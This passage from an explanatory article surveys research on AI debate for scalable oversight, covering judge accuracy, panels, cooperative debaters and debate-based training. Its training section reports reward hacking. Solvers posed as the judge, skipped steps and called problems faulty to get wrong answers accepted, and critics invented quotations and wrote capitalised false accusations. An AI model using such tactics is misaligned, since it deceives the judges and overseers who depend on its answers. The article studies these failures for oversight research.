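The drawback is that a correct argument can lose if its conclusion is too sensitive to the probabilities. The proof therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those findings would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion requires all ten of its claims to be true, ρ is 10, and the method no longer saves work compared with checking the whole argument.

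The method rejects any argument that has no stable version, even a correct one. This caution could rule out many long proofs. The first version of the paper also defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrects the error. The result concerns idealised players, so it doesn't show that real models can be trained to argue this way.

### When debaters can see what the judge can't

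The first experiment on debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues trained a program, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Two other programs then saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent, but only to 74.4 per cent if the dishonest side didn't have to name its digit in advance. Neither side could fake a pixel, so all the evidence the judge saw was genuine.

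Later experiments used questions about short stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not improve the accuracy of human judges, who had limited time to look at the story themselves. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did help on questions from the same collection.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Michael's team suggested three reasons for the difference: their judges couldn't read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when the debate ended.

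In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters also helped human and AI judges who couldn't see the story, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, it was not consistently more accurate with a debate than when it answered alone.

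The gains were therefore clearest when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and they weakened when the judge could read it too. Much of the benefit may come from the debaters finding the right passage. That is still useful to someone who has no time to read a 300-page contract, provided a program checks that every quotation is real. But these results don't show that debate helps people judge reasoning they can already see.

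The choice of comparison can also make debate look better than it is. In many experiments, the consultant has to argue for a false answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant will be right only half the time. A real adviser would normally argue for the answer it thought was right. So researchers also need to know how accurate the judges were before they heard any arguments.

### People judging debates about facts

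In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues measured this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collecting 507 human judgments about ten scientific and technological subjects across five experiments. Each person chose between two statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (true) or that it only funded research into them and then lost interest. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants then chose again.

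Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The published percentages correspond to 19 people correcting a wrong answer and 4 giving up a right one. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for that split, and the researchers' correction for multiple tests raised it to 0.028.

Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Sixteen changed a wrong answer to a right one, and 18 did the reverse. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

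These groups are too small to show how large the benefit is. The people who read debates happened to start out less accurate than those who consulted one model, and the difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. A final score of 57.6 per cent from 92 people is also not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Two other groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points after reading, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, with 58 answers changing from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, so the benefit is probably real, but closer to 10 points than to 16.

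Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helps people with a related question that it didn't cover. Among 89 people, accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent on a new question afterwards. The researchers saw this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not significantly different from guessing.

About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never been developed. Debate raised accuracy from 20 to 44 per cent in this group, and from 62 to 70 per cent among people with the correct general belief. Most of the misinformed group still chose the false statement, which fits Irving and colleagues' worry about judges' prior beliefs.

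Salman Rahman and colleagues studied prior beliefs in a similar way in 2025, using debates about COVID-19 and climate change. As Carro and colleagues describe that work, debate did better than consultancy, but people's accuracy improved less than in the 2026 experiment. People probably hold firmer views on those subjects than on supersonic aircraft. The 2026 participants also started out less accurate, so they had more room to improve. In the earlier study, AI judges told to play a person with particular beliefs did better than both human judges and ordinary AI judges, but Carro and colleagues did not find this.

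### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models. The table compares these models with the people in the main debate experiment. The p-values are adjusted for multiple tests.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
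| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, and the smallest model in the table became much worse. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 4 and people both gave up 10.5 per cent of their right answers after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 18 per cent of its wrong answers and people corrected 35 per cent of theirs, but the model had far fewer wrong answers to correct. These figures therefore don't show that people are simply better judges of debates.

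By the accuracy formula, debate leaves a judge with the human rates no more or less accurate if the judge starts at 0.35/(0.35 + 0.105), or about 77 per cent. If people had started at 85 per cent with the same rates, debate would have lowered their accuracy to about 81 per cent. These estimates are rough because the human spoiling rate comes from only four people. Still, debate can do more harm than good when the judge probably already knows the answer.

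The researchers created AI judges that started out wrong by telling models to adopt a false belief about the subject. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. A model told to hold a belief may keep to it because it is following instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily a debate corrects a model's real mistakes.

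### Several judges instead of one

Human judges scored highest when their votes were combined in panels. Carro and colleagues formed 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each panel would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of panels before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. With more weight given to confident judges, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains had a p-value of 0.028.

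The panels reused judgments from the other experiments, and their members never met, so they are not new evidence that debate works. After the debate, they scored about as well as voting should when three independent judges are each right about 60 per cent of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised the final number of correct panels from 45 to 47, too small a difference to favour either method.

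Letting judges talk to each other after the debate didn't make them more accurate. In groups that did, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. But judges' confidence before any discussion helped predict whether they were right. Those who put it at 75 or more were right 74 per cent of the time. Someone using a panel could accept confident verdicts and send the other cases for further checking.

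Panels of AI judges mostly did no better than single judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, but the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 18 per cent of the time.

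Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. But the judges also had different personas, which varied in traits such as religion and political views, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of variety helped.

### Letting the debaters concede

In most of these experiments, the debaters had to keep defending their assigned answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with letting them cooperate. In each of up to five turns, two models looked for the exact point where they disagreed, and each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model read the discussion and gave the final answer.

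The researchers used hard multiple-choice questions in science and other academic subjects. They also had two models advise the judge separately, each writing as many turns as in a discussion. The table shows how often the judge was right under each arrangement, and how often the stronger of the two models was right on its own.

| Pair of models | Stronger model alone | Separate advice | Fixed-side debate | Cooperation |
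|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Jiang and colleagues used only the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were right 19.6 per cent of the time alone, 49.2 per cent with debate and 62.1 per cent with cooperation. Choosing at random between the two answers would give 50 per cent, so debate did no better than chance on average.

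Always accepting the stronger model's answer beat cooperation on average, but this requires knowing which model is stronger. Cooperation did best with the second pair, while separate advice was better with the first. GPT-4o adopted Claude's answer in 86 per cent of its moves, so the result depended largely on Claude, which did poorly on the hardest set of questions.

When the models cooperated, they agreed at the end of at least 96 per cent of discussions, and the judge accepted their answer in nearly all of those. More than a third of the discussions must therefore have ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer. The judge gets no warning of this when the models agree, whereas a debate keeps the disagreement visible. When the researchers tried different judges with the first pair, the weakest judges did better with cooperation and the stronger ones slightly better with debate.

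The results also depend on Jiang and colleagues' assumption that the models would follow instructions and try to find the truth. The researchers acknowledged that a dishonest model could defeat either method. The tests excluded every question on which both models made the same mistake. Neither method is likely to catch those mistakes, because neither model would challenge them.

### Debate as a way to train models

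Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, so the finished system need not hold a debate each time it answers a question. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If nobody has the right answers, developers can use another AI model as the judge that assigns the scores. The model being trained then learns to give whatever answers the judge scores highly, including wrong ones, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

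*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how a model can learn to get wrong answers past a judge when there is no critic. In one experiment, a small model practised school maths problems with a judge of the same size. The share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 78 to 99 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 61 to 43 per cent. With a judge nearly five times as large, acceptance rose from 66 to 78 per cent and accuracy stayed at 61 per cent. Training on the true answers instead raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

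Even the larger judge accepted some plain mistakes. In one answer it accepted, the small model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

In August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that training against a critic reduces exploitation of the judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model learned to be both solver and critic. The judge evaluated each solution eight times, and if it accepted the solution six times, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

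The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent with true answers as the reward. The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on a judge, or 45 per cent. It made a more important difference after the peak, when accuracy fell without a critic as training went on but stayed near its highest level with one. Developers who don't have the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

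Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in its solution as if it were the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all solutions later. The solver also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems faulty. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem faulty, but it didn't exploit the judge in the same way.

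The evidence comes from three training runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the higher peak, because they treat repeated answers to the same problem as separate cases. The runs with a critic also used a learning rate a quarter as large and spent half the training on criticism, so the solver changed more slowly, which may explain some of the delay before exploitation. Runs with a critic also needed more training to reach their peak, so this method takes more compute.

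### Why the critic needs limits

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a critic with only 100 words may not be able to explain some subtle errors.

In most runs, the critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but this had little lasting effect. The critic often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end, because it scored points only when the judge rejected the solution. It found some real gaps, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Training had rewarded false alarms as long as they persuaded the judge.

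This was worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and wrote accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. A reply gave no advantage with the normal judge. The solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations in its replies.

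L. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a different result. By Kenton and colleagues' account, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of the problems before training, and they limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, which they think explains the difference. But their own early runs failed in much the same way, and they expect critics to exploit judges unless something restrains them.

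In another test, a critic trained with the true answers became quite good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A better critic is therefore of limited use if the judge can't recognise a good objection. All these training experiments used mathematics, where researchers could check the results. Without known answers, it would be much harder to notice that a model had learned to persuade rather than to reason.

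### When to prefer debate to a single critique

For most single decisions, a critique the judge can test is a better choice than debate because it takes less work. Debate is more promising in three situations, although the evidence for each is incomplete.

First, the answer may rest on a long chain of steps, any one of which the judge could check. Each side should then say exactly which step it disputes, as Bob did with Alice's count. In a financial model with 400 formulas, for example, the critic should say "cell D14 counts the March revenue twice" rather than "the growth assumptions are too optimistic", which doesn't narrow the dispute. If the critic believes the conclusion is wrong but can't find the fault, more rounds won't help. The author should provide a version that is easier to check, or the judge should leave the question open.

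Second, the debaters may have read something that the judge can't read in full. The evidence for debate is clearest in this case, and it comes from the experiments with hidden stories. The judge should see exact, independently verified quotations, with enough surrounding text to show what they mean.

Third, the critic may be inclined to object to everything, either because of its training or because it benefits from winning. The solver should then be able to reply, particularly if the judge is too weak to test the objection. A reply can expose an invented quotation, but only if the judge checks the original.

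A judge who already knows the subject well should be wary of debate, because it may introduce more errors than it corrects. If there is no reason to doubt either model's honesty, letting the models concede may work better than making them argue opposite sides, especially when the judge is weak. The judge should still test the answer they agree on.

Both systems should commit to an answer before the debate and argue within a strict word limit. The judge should record an answer and a confidence level before reading any of the debate. If there are several judges, they should vote before discussing it, since in these experiments discussion made people more confident but no more accurate.
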